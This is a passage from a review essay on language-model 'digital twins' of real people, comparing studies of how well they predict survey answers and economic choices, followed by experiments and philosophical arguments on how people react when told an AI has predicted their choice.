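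## Simulations of real people built from interviews and surveys

A digital twin is a language model given one real person's survey answers, or the transcript of a long conversation, and told to respond as that person would. It usually starts from what people say about themselves, whereas Cross-Centaur learned from their choices in earlier tasks. Two large studies of digital twins seem to disagree about how much this information improves predictions. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys gave much better predictions than demographic facts alone, while Peng and colleagues found that more than 500 earlier answers gave almost no improvement over demographic facts.

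### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In 2024, Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each. The system followed a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and added follow-up questions. The script covered the person's life story and subjects such as family, education and experience of arrest. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

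To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt containing material about that person and told it to imitate them. The prompt never included the person's answer to the question being asked. The table gives the results for 150 survey questions.

| Forecaster | Answers predicted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
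| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The twin built from both kinds of material closes about two thirds of the gap: (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3). Its normalised accuracy is 92%, compared with 75% for always predicting the most common answer.

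The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage over the others because it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. Before this training, the open model scored 69.0% with the same material. When the researchers trained it with only demographic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%, so most of its success depended on the interviews and surveys. Gradient-boosted trees, the method behind BEAST-GB, scored 72.6% after similar training on survey answers. Opus 5.5 did as well without seeing anyone's answers to the questions.

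The model can make some of these predictions largely by looking up answers in the interview. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with questions in the interview script, but people also volunteered information the script didn't ask for. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

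A much shorter interview would have been nearly as useful. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, keeping about three quarters of the interview's advantage over predicting the most common answer. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the predictions depended mainly on the facts and opinions people gave rather than on how they spoke.

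Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The interviews are not public, for privacy reasons, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Choices for real money

The interviews and surveys did not help predict choices in the economic games, in which players decide how to divide money with someone else, how much to trust a partner, or how much to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual choices.

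| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Twin with the interview | 0.28 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the twins were not statistically significant, and none did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People were fairly consistent from one session to the next, so their choices were predictable in principle, although the gap between 0.28 and 0.21 leaves limited room to show improvement.

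The fine-tuned model had a lower error, 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. That can work because another single guess can have a lower error on this measure than the average. Suppose seven people out of ten give away half their money and three give nothing. Predicting the average gift, 0.35, for everyone produces an average error of 0.21. Predicting 0.5 for everyone reduces the error to 0.15, without any information about who is generous.

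Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is plausible, since interviews and surveys both record what people say rather than what they do. The same material did help with the personality questionnaire, where it closed about half of the gap between predicting the average and retest agreement. The results from the games do not show that self-reports are useless for predicting behaviour in general. The games were unfamiliar, and the model's own tendency to choose like a textbook rational agent could have hidden whatever the interviews revealed.

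A model can close two thirds of the gap between a generic survey answer and a person's own answer, and still be unable to predict whether that person will share $10. For anyone interested in decisions, this is the most important limit on Park and colleagues' results.

### Twins in 19 new studies

Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, the data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. More than half of its questions come from personality tests, and the rest cover demographics, reasoning, economic preferences, pricing and classic experiments on bias. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person's twin.

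| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is the distance-based score, not the share of exact matches. Twins given the full set of answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given the 14 demographic facts. The full set made more difference to the correlation, which compares people on the same question. But with a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers still account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation was above zero even without any personal data because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.

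The choice of model does not explain these weak results. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but none did better than GPT-4.1, and Centaur did worse. The best set-up they found, GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output set to zero, raised the correlation only to 0.23.

The 500 answers may contain little information about the new questions. To check, the researchers trained a conventional program on the same personal data and up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this program after it was trained on 180 people, even though they had no access to anyone's answers to the new questions. But the twins did not use all the information in the data. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression in a similar way, and it explained 9.0% of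 people's deviations from the average answer, about twice as much as the best twins.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people.

The digital twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal data than to those of the people they were meant to imitate.

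A narrow spread is a fault if the twins are supposed to stand in for a population, but a good individual forecaster should produce one. Suppose that people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of σ, and that forecasts with the right average have a standard deviation of kσ and a correlation of r with the real answers. The average squared error is then

σ²(1 + k² − 2rk)

which is smallest when k = r. A forecaster who knows little about how people differ should therefore stay close to the average. Ahn and colleagues report that the spread of the best twins in Peng and colleagues' data was typically 63% of the human spread, and their results imply a correlation of about 0.21. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an error of 1.13σ², whereas giving everyone the average answer would produce an error of σ². By this standard, the twins varied too much for how little they knew.

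This helps explain why Ahn and colleagues could beat the twins by predicting the average answer of the other participants. It also suggests that making twins as varied as people is the wrong goal for individual prediction. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose to 93% of the human level. But Ahn and colleagues estimate that the model then captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about each person's answer to a particular question.

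**Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the full twins relied heavily on demographics. The comparison is suggestive but somewhat unfair, because real people's answers reflect moods and slips that no model could reproduce, while two versions of one model share many tendencies. Even so, Park and colleagues' twins passed a similar test. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the real person on 73% of questions, but matched a twin with no personal data on only 64%. For twins given only demographic facts, the figures were 61% and 75%.

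**Unequal accuracy.** Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. The researchers suspect this is because some groups are under-represented in the model's training data. Another possible reason is that people with strong views choose answers near the ends of the scale, so predictions close to the middle miss by more.

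In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) show how an average can hide this problem. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a low average error would still be weak evidence that a twin works for unusual people.

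Richer data can narrow some of these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys to the prompt reduced the gap in accuracy between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, and between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered when asked the same questions again, except for religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

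**Ideological bias.** The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and a better opinion of technology. For example, the twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive. This would be a serious problem for a company that used twins to find out whether its customers objected to tracking, because the error would favour the company. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean towards liberal or conservative answers, but a model could pass that test and still overstate people's approval of technology.

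**Hyper-rationality.** The twins answered factual questions too accurately and made too few of the usual human mistakes. When people estimate the number of African countries, their guesses tend to move towards a number they have just seen. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports that the twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54, whatever number came first. It also reports that in a repeated guessing task, only 30% of people consistently chose the option most likely to be right, while all the models did.

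The twins sometimes reproduced a bias when the experiment was famous. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one. The underlying model had probably learned the classic result from its training text, so success on well-known experiments is poor evidence that a model can predict people's biases in new situations.

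Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, some of them the same as Peng and colleagues'. Interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of them but did not change the eighth, hyper-rationality in the money games. Fine-tuning replaced it with the opposite error, making the simulated players too generous.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers score the twins. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study computed correlations across the questions each person answered, which can be high even if a model has no information about the person. The personality results seem to show this problem. Twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, yet their average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone.

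But scoring cannot explain the whole difference. On survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues now report a correlation of 0.64 between the combined twins' answers and people's real answers, compared with 0.76 between people's real answers and their own retest. This measure appears to compare people on the same question, as Peng and colleagues' does. It tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation because it estimates the link between the attitudes behind the answers, but that would hardly account for the gap between 0.20 and 0.64. Park and colleagues' best twins also beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, while Peng and colleagues' twins did worse than guessing the average answer.

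The choice of model matters a little. An earlier analysis of Park and colleagues' data used GPT-4o, and *Synthetic Personalities* reports its normalised accuracy, taken from an earlier version of the paper, as 86%, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. That improvement is much too small to explain the disagreement, especially since newer models did not make Peng and colleagues' twins more accurate.

The most convincing explanation is that the prompts for Park and colleagues' twins contained information much closer to what was being predicted. Those prompts included a person's answers to most of the General Social Survey, and the test questions came from the same survey. Someone's confidence in one public institution is a good clue to their confidence in another. Peng and colleagues' twins used results from personality tests and reasoning puzzles to predict answers to questions about unfamiliar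 articles, products and jobs.

*Synthetic Personalities* supports this explanation, because it scored twins in nearly the same way as Peng and colleagues but took both the input and the test questions from one survey. Its twins represented 500 members of a long-running German household panel. Three small open models used up to 766 of each person's answers to predict 183 others, mostly chosen at random. The highest correlation was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. In one comparison, adding personal data to the prompt improved accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in Peng and colleagues' study. Many of the questions were about circumstances such as work, housing and migration, where one fact often implies another.

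The amount of data seems to matter less than its relevance. In *Psychometric Comparability*, digital twins given only the answers most relevant to personality predicted people's responses to a personality questionnaire nearly as well as twins given all the data. Park and colleagues' experiment with shortened interviews also suggests this.

The kind of question also matters, even with the same people and the same model. Ahn and colleagues used questions that participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice to estimate how much of the variation between people was stable and specific to a question, excluding any general habit of giving high or low answers. On ten questions about support for policies, these differences made up 55.7% of the variation, and the twins captured 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 other questions, they made up 49.7%, and the twins captured only 0.4 points.

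However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. A person's party may explain their support for a familiar policy but not their reaction to a new political situation. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the other 29 questions were hard because the personal data lacked the relevant information or because the model failed to use it.

The twins failed mainly because they missed stable differences between people, not because people answered inconsistently. Across all the repeated questions, 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations from the average answer was stable. The twins explained 5.3% of the total variation, or about 9% of what a perfect forecaster could. People's earlier answers to the same questions predicted their later answers far better, so these people were a good deal more predictable than the twins' accuracy suggested.

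Experiments are an especially hard test of individual prediction. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. One tested whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their digital twins, a fairly good match. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their choices and their twins' was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. Even at the highest correlation, 0.26, using the twins' data would improve statistical precision by at most as much as recruiting about 7% more people.

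Together, the follow-ups suggest that both original studies are right about what they tested. Twins are good at filling in missing answers in a detailed record of someone's attitudes and circumstances. They are much worse at predicting how that person will respond to something new, and there is little evidence yet that a longer interview would fix this.

### Computers compared with friends and spouses

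None of these studies compares twins with people who know the person well. The best-known comparison is still the 2015 study by Wu Youyou and colleagues, in which only spouses rivalled a computer that judged personality from Facebook Likes. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused the predictions, explains that they came from a form of linear regression. The researchers trained the program to predict questionnaire scores from Likes in one group of volunteers and tested it on others. Friends had no such training in how people fill in questionnaires, so the computer had an advantage unrelated to knowing the person.

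Language models can make similar judgments without special training. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred people's personalities from social media, and Facebook friends rated 68 of those people. The models were roughly as accurate as the friends, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's own questionnaires. However, 68 people is a small sample, and a Facebook friend may be a distant acquaintance.

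In 2026, the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reported that language models scored the personalities of more than 160 people from video diaries or recordings of their passing thoughts, and that the scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family do. But the same article says that the study did not test how AI compares with friends or family. The preprint's abstract says that the models matched or exceeded "established benchmarks", so the comparison was with agreement rates from earlier research on other people. The published version, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), does not add a direct comparison.

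All three studies also use people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answer. A wife who rates her husband as less agreeable than he rates himself will lose points, even if she is right about how he behaves. A computer that beat her at this task still might not predict his decisions better, since Park and colleagues' more detailed twins predicted personality scores better than simpler ones did, but not choices made for money.

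A fairer test, which nobody seems to have published, would have participants' partners and close friends predict the same survey answers and paid choices that the twins predict. It would include new situations as well as familiar attitudes, and score all the predictions against what the participants later did.

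## What people do when they are told they have been predicted

In most of the studies so far, people chose without knowing what a model had predicted. Outside the laboratory they may well find out, which could change what they do. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, concerns someone who knows that a predictor has forecast their choice but doesn't know what the forecast was. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado turned the puzzle into a series of experiments with 1,305 people, most of whom played for real money.

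### Newcomb's problem with an AI predictor

Each participant saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could not change what was in the boxes.

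| Choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column. Philosophers call choosing both for this reason causal reasoning, because it counts only what the choice can cause. Evidential reasoning also counts what the choice reveals about the AI's prediction. If the AI is a good predictor, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually find it empty.

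In the control groups, a random device filled Box B instead of an AI.

| Study | What decided the contents of Box B | People who took only B |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | Random wheel | 26% |
| First | AI | 41% |
| Second (601 people) | Random generator | 15% |
| Second | AI | 45% |
| Second | AI, after a conversation with it | 42% |

No AI actually predicted the participants' choices. In the first study, the program always "predicted" that people would take only Box B. In the second, some participants first chatted with GPT-4.1 about an expensive purchase and their attitude to risk. It then described their personality and told them it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference, so mentioning an AI prediction was apparently enough to influence people's choices.

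Pooling their two studies, Naito and Shirado report that the AI raised the odds of giving up the sure dollar by a factor of 3.39. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. In the first study, the odds roughly doubled, from 26/74 to 41/59. In the second, the odds rose by a factor of about 4.3, while the share of people who gave up the dollar rose by a factor of about 2.8.

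Across both studies, 42.9% of the people facing the AI took only Box B, and each of them lost exactly $1 by doing so. If the AI always predicts "only B", taking both boxes pays $4, so they lose a quarter of what they could have earned, and the average loss across everyone facing the AI is 10.7%. If it always predicts "both", taking both pays $1, so they lose all of it, and the average loss is 42.9%.

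### Did people trust the AI enough?

Even for someone who accepts evidential reasoning, taking only Box B makes sense only if the AI is accurate enough. Let p be the chance that its prediction matches the person's choice. Taking only Box B then pays 3p on average, and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − p). The first is larger when

3p > 4 − 3p, or p > 2/3.

Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so the average participant should have taken both boxes on either kind of reasoning. Because the prize is small, the AI has to be unusually accurate for taking only Box B to be worth more. In the usual version of the puzzle, where Box A holds $1,000 and Box B may hold $1 million, an accuracy of just over 50% is enough.

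This doesn't show that everyone who gave up the dollar miscalculated. If half the participants had put the accuracy at 50% and the other half at 74%, the average would still be 62%, and those who said 74% would have had a good evidential reason to take only Box B. But then the people who took only Box B should have given higher estimates than the people who took both, and the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

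The survey also asked only how often the AI would match the choice the person had just made, but working out which choice is better requires the AI's accuracy for the other choice too. If the AI is right about people who take only Box B with probability a, and about people who take both boxes with probability b, taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when a + b is more than 4/3. People who took only Box B were asked about a but not b, so someone who put a at 62% would still have acted sensibly if they thought b was above 71%.

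Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI made people more inclined to treat their choice as evidence of what had been predicted. The statistical support is only modest, with an estimated 82.6% probability that people reasoned this way more often with the AI than with the random generator, below the 95% that researchers usually require.

Participants' explanations suggest several motives. One person assumed that a highly accurate AI would have foreseen their choice, so they committed to Box B, which is evidential reasoning. Others tried to outwit the AI. After the conversation, one expected it to predict that they would go for the guaranteed dollar, so they took only Box B. This plan was self-defeating because Box B was empty if the AI had predicted "both". That participant gave up a dollar to defy the AI, so their choice is little evidence that they trusted it.

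People who like taking risks were also more likely to take only Box B. They may have seen Box B as the gamble and Box A as the safe option, overlooking that taking both boxes includes the gamble. Some confusion of this kind seems likely, because 15% to 26% of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, a choice that neither kind of reasoning justifies. Confusion about AI is a less likely explanation, because people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B. Belief in free will made no detectable difference.

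The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so the experiments give good evidence that telling people about an AI prediction changes what some of them do. They give much weaker evidence about why.

### Human experts and repeated predictions

The effect is not limited to AI. In a third study, 303 people read three imaginary situations with the same structure as the box problem. In one, a company has interviewed a job applicant and predicted whether the applicant will also interview elsewhere. It makes offers only to applicants it expects not to, and it has already decided. Declining another company's interview is like taking only Box B, and it can no longer affect the offer.

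Without a prediction, people made choices of this kind 10.6% of the time. The share rose to 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and to 36.6% when a human expert did. Some participants objected to AI making such decisions at all, which may explain part of the difference. The choices were hypothetical, and a real applicant might reasonably doubt that the company's decision was final.

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and learned the AI's prediction after each choice. The AI always predicted "only B" for one group and "both" for the other. The predictions didn't depend on what people did, yet the overall share that were correct rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Nearly all of the increase came from the "both" group, where 69% of people were taking both boxes by the fifth round. Accuracy in the other group stayed at about one half.

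Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because someone made it. The description is fair, but people may have learned from the money alone, without any belief in the AI's ability to predict them. In the group where the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing that round and had a good reason to take both next time. In the other group, people who took only Box B got $3 each time and may not have noticed that they could have had $4 by taking both. People's average estimate of the AI's accuracy barely moved from 57.6%.

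Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures, because a company that acts on its predictions can change people's choices in ways that make the predictions look accurate. For example, if a shop predicts that someone won't buy any books and stops showing them books, its prediction will probably be right.

### Defying a stated prediction

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) told some participants the prediction before they chose, which never happened in the box game. Each of the 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to a stranger. A program used facts such as age, gender, education and income to predict whether each person would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points. Those who were told the prediction saw a message such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points".

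The researchers expected reactance, the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom. Reactance can drive people to do the opposite of what they think others want or expect. The researchers theorized that people value believing they have free will, and that a correct forecast weakens this belief. People can then restore it by choosing something else, even if they lose something by doing so.

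People who saw a prediction were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range than people who saw none. But they gave less on average, 31.5% of their points compared with 35.8%. Much of the change happened within the predicted range, so a person could give less and still match the prediction.

It is doubtful whether giving less was a form of defiance. Someone told that they will give 51 to 100 points could also defy the program by giving 150, but few people seem to have defied it by giving more. The prediction may instead have led people to think that a gift of 51 points was normal. Gorny and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference in what people thought others would give or in what they considered appropriate.

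Another comparison also counts against defiance as the full explanation. In a third group, a person the researchers described as an expert decided whether participants would see their predictions. Participants whose expert rejected the program had no prediction to defy, but they still gave only about 29% of their points. The difference between them and people who saw a prediction was not statistically significant.

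There is some evidence that a minority rebelled. Among people who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire, those who saw a prediction ended up nearly four percentage points further below the predicted range. The other half showed no significant effect. The analysis was exploratory, and a significant effect in only one half is weak evidence that the halves differ.

Participants also had little reason to take the program seriously. The researchers told them that it was 85% better than a random guess. This was true, since the program was right 61.7% of the time and a random guess among three ranges would be right 33.3% of the time. But about 70% of the data fell in the middle range, so always guessing that range would apparently have been more accurate. A better predictor might provoke a stronger reaction. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people chose between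 pairs of card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when they believed that the test was moderately or highly accurate than when they believed it was poor. Their pay did not depend on their choices, so they lost no money by going against a prediction.

These experiments suggest that few people set out to defy a prediction when money is at stake. Philosophers have been more interested in what happens if someone does.

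### Can an announced prediction be right?

If someone always does the opposite of what they hear predicted, any yes-or-no prediction announced to them will be wrong, though one kept secret from them can still be right. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability because it seems to conflict with the idea that perfect knowledge of causes would allow perfect prediction.

Defying a prediction in this way doesn't require free will or even a mind. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a hypothetical box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when it is given the prediction "green", and green when it is given "red". Anyone could build one, and its wiring fully determines its behaviour. A predictor who must give the box the prediction will always be wrong, and a faster computer would not help,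 because the box acts only after it receives the prediction.

The predictor has no way to allow for its own influence. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish an observer outside the universe, who could in principle foresee everything in it, from a predictor inside, whose predictions help cause what happens. Ismael argues that the paradox also rests on a mistaken picture of a predictor that knows everything. Nothing inside the universe can gather all the facts that would settle the future, because there could always be an influence it has not yet detected.

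The brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that a prediction could fail even if the person told about it did not try to defy it. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagined a scientist who writes a complete description of someone's brain and shows it to them. If the description covers only their breathing, the scientist can allow for the excitement of reading it. For example, if a person who reads the rate r will then breathe 12 + 0.2r times a minute, the scientist should write 15, since 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 15. But MacKay argued that no such correction is possible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change the state it describes. The description may be correct while the scientist keeps it secret, but the person would still be wrong to believe it.

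MacKay's argument is much stronger for complete descriptions of a brain than for predictions of a choice, because a prediction can stay correct despite many changes in the brain, as long as they don't change the decision. Someone who reads "you will order coffee" is in a slightly different brain state afterwards, but may well still order coffee.

An announced forecast can stay accurate in more cases if it gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Let q be the announced probability that someone will say yes, and g(q) the probability that they say yes after hearing it. The forecast is self-consistent if g(q) = q. For example, if a person ignored all forecasts and said yes 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% would be self-consistent.

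| Reaction to the forecast | Chance of yes, g(q) | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.8 | 80% |
| Partly defies it | 0.8 − 0.5q | 53% |
| Defies it completely | 1 − q | 50% |
| Goes along with it completely | q | Any |

Telling the partly defiant person that the chance is 80% lowers the real chance to 40%, while announcing 53% makes the real chance 53%. For the pure contrarian, whose real chance is always 100% minus the forecast, only a forecast of 50% is correct. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used such a contrarian to argue that people can falsify probabilities as easily as definite predictions, by turning an r% forecast into a frequency of (100 − r)%. He did not mention that a 50% forecast would still be correct.

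A 50% forecast is correct but useless, because someone with no information would give the same one. Its correctness also depends on the contrarian defying the forecast by degrees, becoming gradually less likely to say yes as the forecast rises. A cruder contrarian always says no when the forecast is above 50% and yes when it is below. For them, a forecast of exactly 50% is correct only if they are then equally likely to say yes or no. If they always say yes at 50%, no announced probability is correct.

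Whenever g has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. At q = 0 the real chance cannot be below the forecast, and at q = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal at some q from 0 to 1. The economist Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning to argue that pollsters could publish correct election forecasts even though voters react to them. Scriven replied that voters' reactions may jump. Suppose that 55% of voters support a candidate, but that support will fall by 10 points if a published forecast shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50% will produce a vote of 45%, and a forecast of 50% or less will produce a vote of 55%, so no published forecast can be correct.

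The last row of the table is the most troubling. If someone does whatever they hear predicted, every forecast comes true, and the forecaster can choose which one to announce. A perfect record with such a person reflects the forecaster's influence over them rather than knowledge of them, and someone could use that influence deliberately.

### Working out a hidden prediction

Scriven also argued that keeping a prediction secret may not save it, because a contrarian may be able to work it out. A driver whose insurer turns down an application can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully and avoid one. Scriven's general argument assumes that the person wants above all to be unpredictable, has all the predictor's information and can finish calculating before choosing. It then runs as follows:

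1. Suppose that the information implies that the person will choose option A.
2. The person has the same information, so they reach the same conclusion.
3. They therefore choose something else.
4. So the information implied a false prediction, or it implied none at all.

Scriven concluded that some human behaviour will always be unpredictable, however much psychologists learn, although they may be able to explain it afterwards.

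In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson identified a gap in the argument, which assumes that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. Each is trying to work out what the other will do, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose that each must go through all of the other's steps and then take at least one more. If the predictor takes p steps and the contrarian takes c, both can finish only if p is at least c + 1 and c is at least p + 1, which is impossible.

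If only the predictor finishes calculating, it succeeds because the contrarian never learns the prediction. If only the contrarian finishes, the predictor has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that any predictor could face a contrarian it cannot predict, but any contrarian could equally face a predictor that succeeds. Scriven needed one contrarian who could defeat every possible predictor. A contrarian who could calculate without limit might do so, but if the predictor were equally unlimited, neither would ever finish.

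This reply seems right, and it means that whether someone can defy a hidden prediction depends partly on who has more information and computing power. A player with a copy of the key-press program could reliably beat it, because the program was simple and used no information the player lacked. Someone facing a company with a large model and years of private records probably couldn't work out what it had predicted. They could still toss a coin to be less predictable, but most people don't want to choose a job or a treatment that way.

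### Predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers think that the person making a choice should not try to predict it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with an imaginary case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. If you believe them, you can predict the walk from the evidence. Deciding to go for a walk would also give you a view of your future, but that view would be based on reasons for walking.

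The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and claimed that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, meaning that people should not assign probabilities to which option they will choose while they are still deciding. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues from betting, since asking what someone would pay for a bet on an event is a common way to measure how probable they think it is.

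*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) illustrates Levi's argument with a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose she prefers red, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders it. If she buys the bet for $9 and orders red anyway, she gains $1. She would profit at any price below $10, so the bet is worth the full $10 to her. If the price she would pay measures her probability of ordering red, she must be certain that she will order it. But then white is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that she should not have such a probability while deliberating. He calls having one useless rather than incoherent, because she cannot use it to work out which wine is better.

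In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz rejects this argument. He says a diner may be willing to buy the bet and order red without being willing to buy the bet on its own. If she suspects that she may weaken and order white, she would be foolish to pay $10, because the most she could do is break even. Levi answers that in his example she controls both the bet and the order, which rules out such doubts. If she has them, she does not fully control the order and is predicting it rather than deciding it.

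Levi's answer protects his argument, but it shows only that bets are a bad way to measure what the diner expects, since a bet gives her a reason to act so that she wins. She may still have expectations about what she will do.

Hájek holds that the whole thesis is false, and that it would also damage probability theory. The usual formula for the probability of a headache given red wine is

P(headache | red) = P(headache and red) / P(red).

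If the diner has no probability for ordering red, the right-hand side of the formula has no value. But she needs to know the chance of a headache if she orders red. Levi's side could reply by treating such conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from the formula. The calculations for Newcomb's problem work this way, using the chance that the AI predicted "only B" given that someone takes only Box B, but not the chance that they will take it.

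The dispute is only about what people should believe about their own choices. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separates it from the stronger idea that a free choice might also be unpredictable to an observer with full information. Levi's argument does not support that idea.

Ismael explains why the person making a decision is in a special position to predict it. If they ask themselves "What will I decide?", they cannot get the answer wrong, because whatever they settle on is their decision. In this sense a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction, and the person is free to pick the answer they like best. They can still be wrong about what they will do, though. Someone who decides to raise a hand will nearly always do it, but people often decide to exercise more this month and then don't.

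Forecasts of people's own behaviour are most useful to them when they can't settle that behaviour by deciding now. Someone considering a year's gym membership needs to know how often they will go in November, but they can't settle that today. Even Levi's argument allows them to assign a probability to those visits. If a model trained on their past habits predicts three visits a month, they have good reason to pay by the visit, and they are still making the decision themselves if they act on that prediction.

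## Steering a person's choices with a model of that person

A company can steer people with predictions it keeps private if it can forecast how they would react to each thing it might show them.

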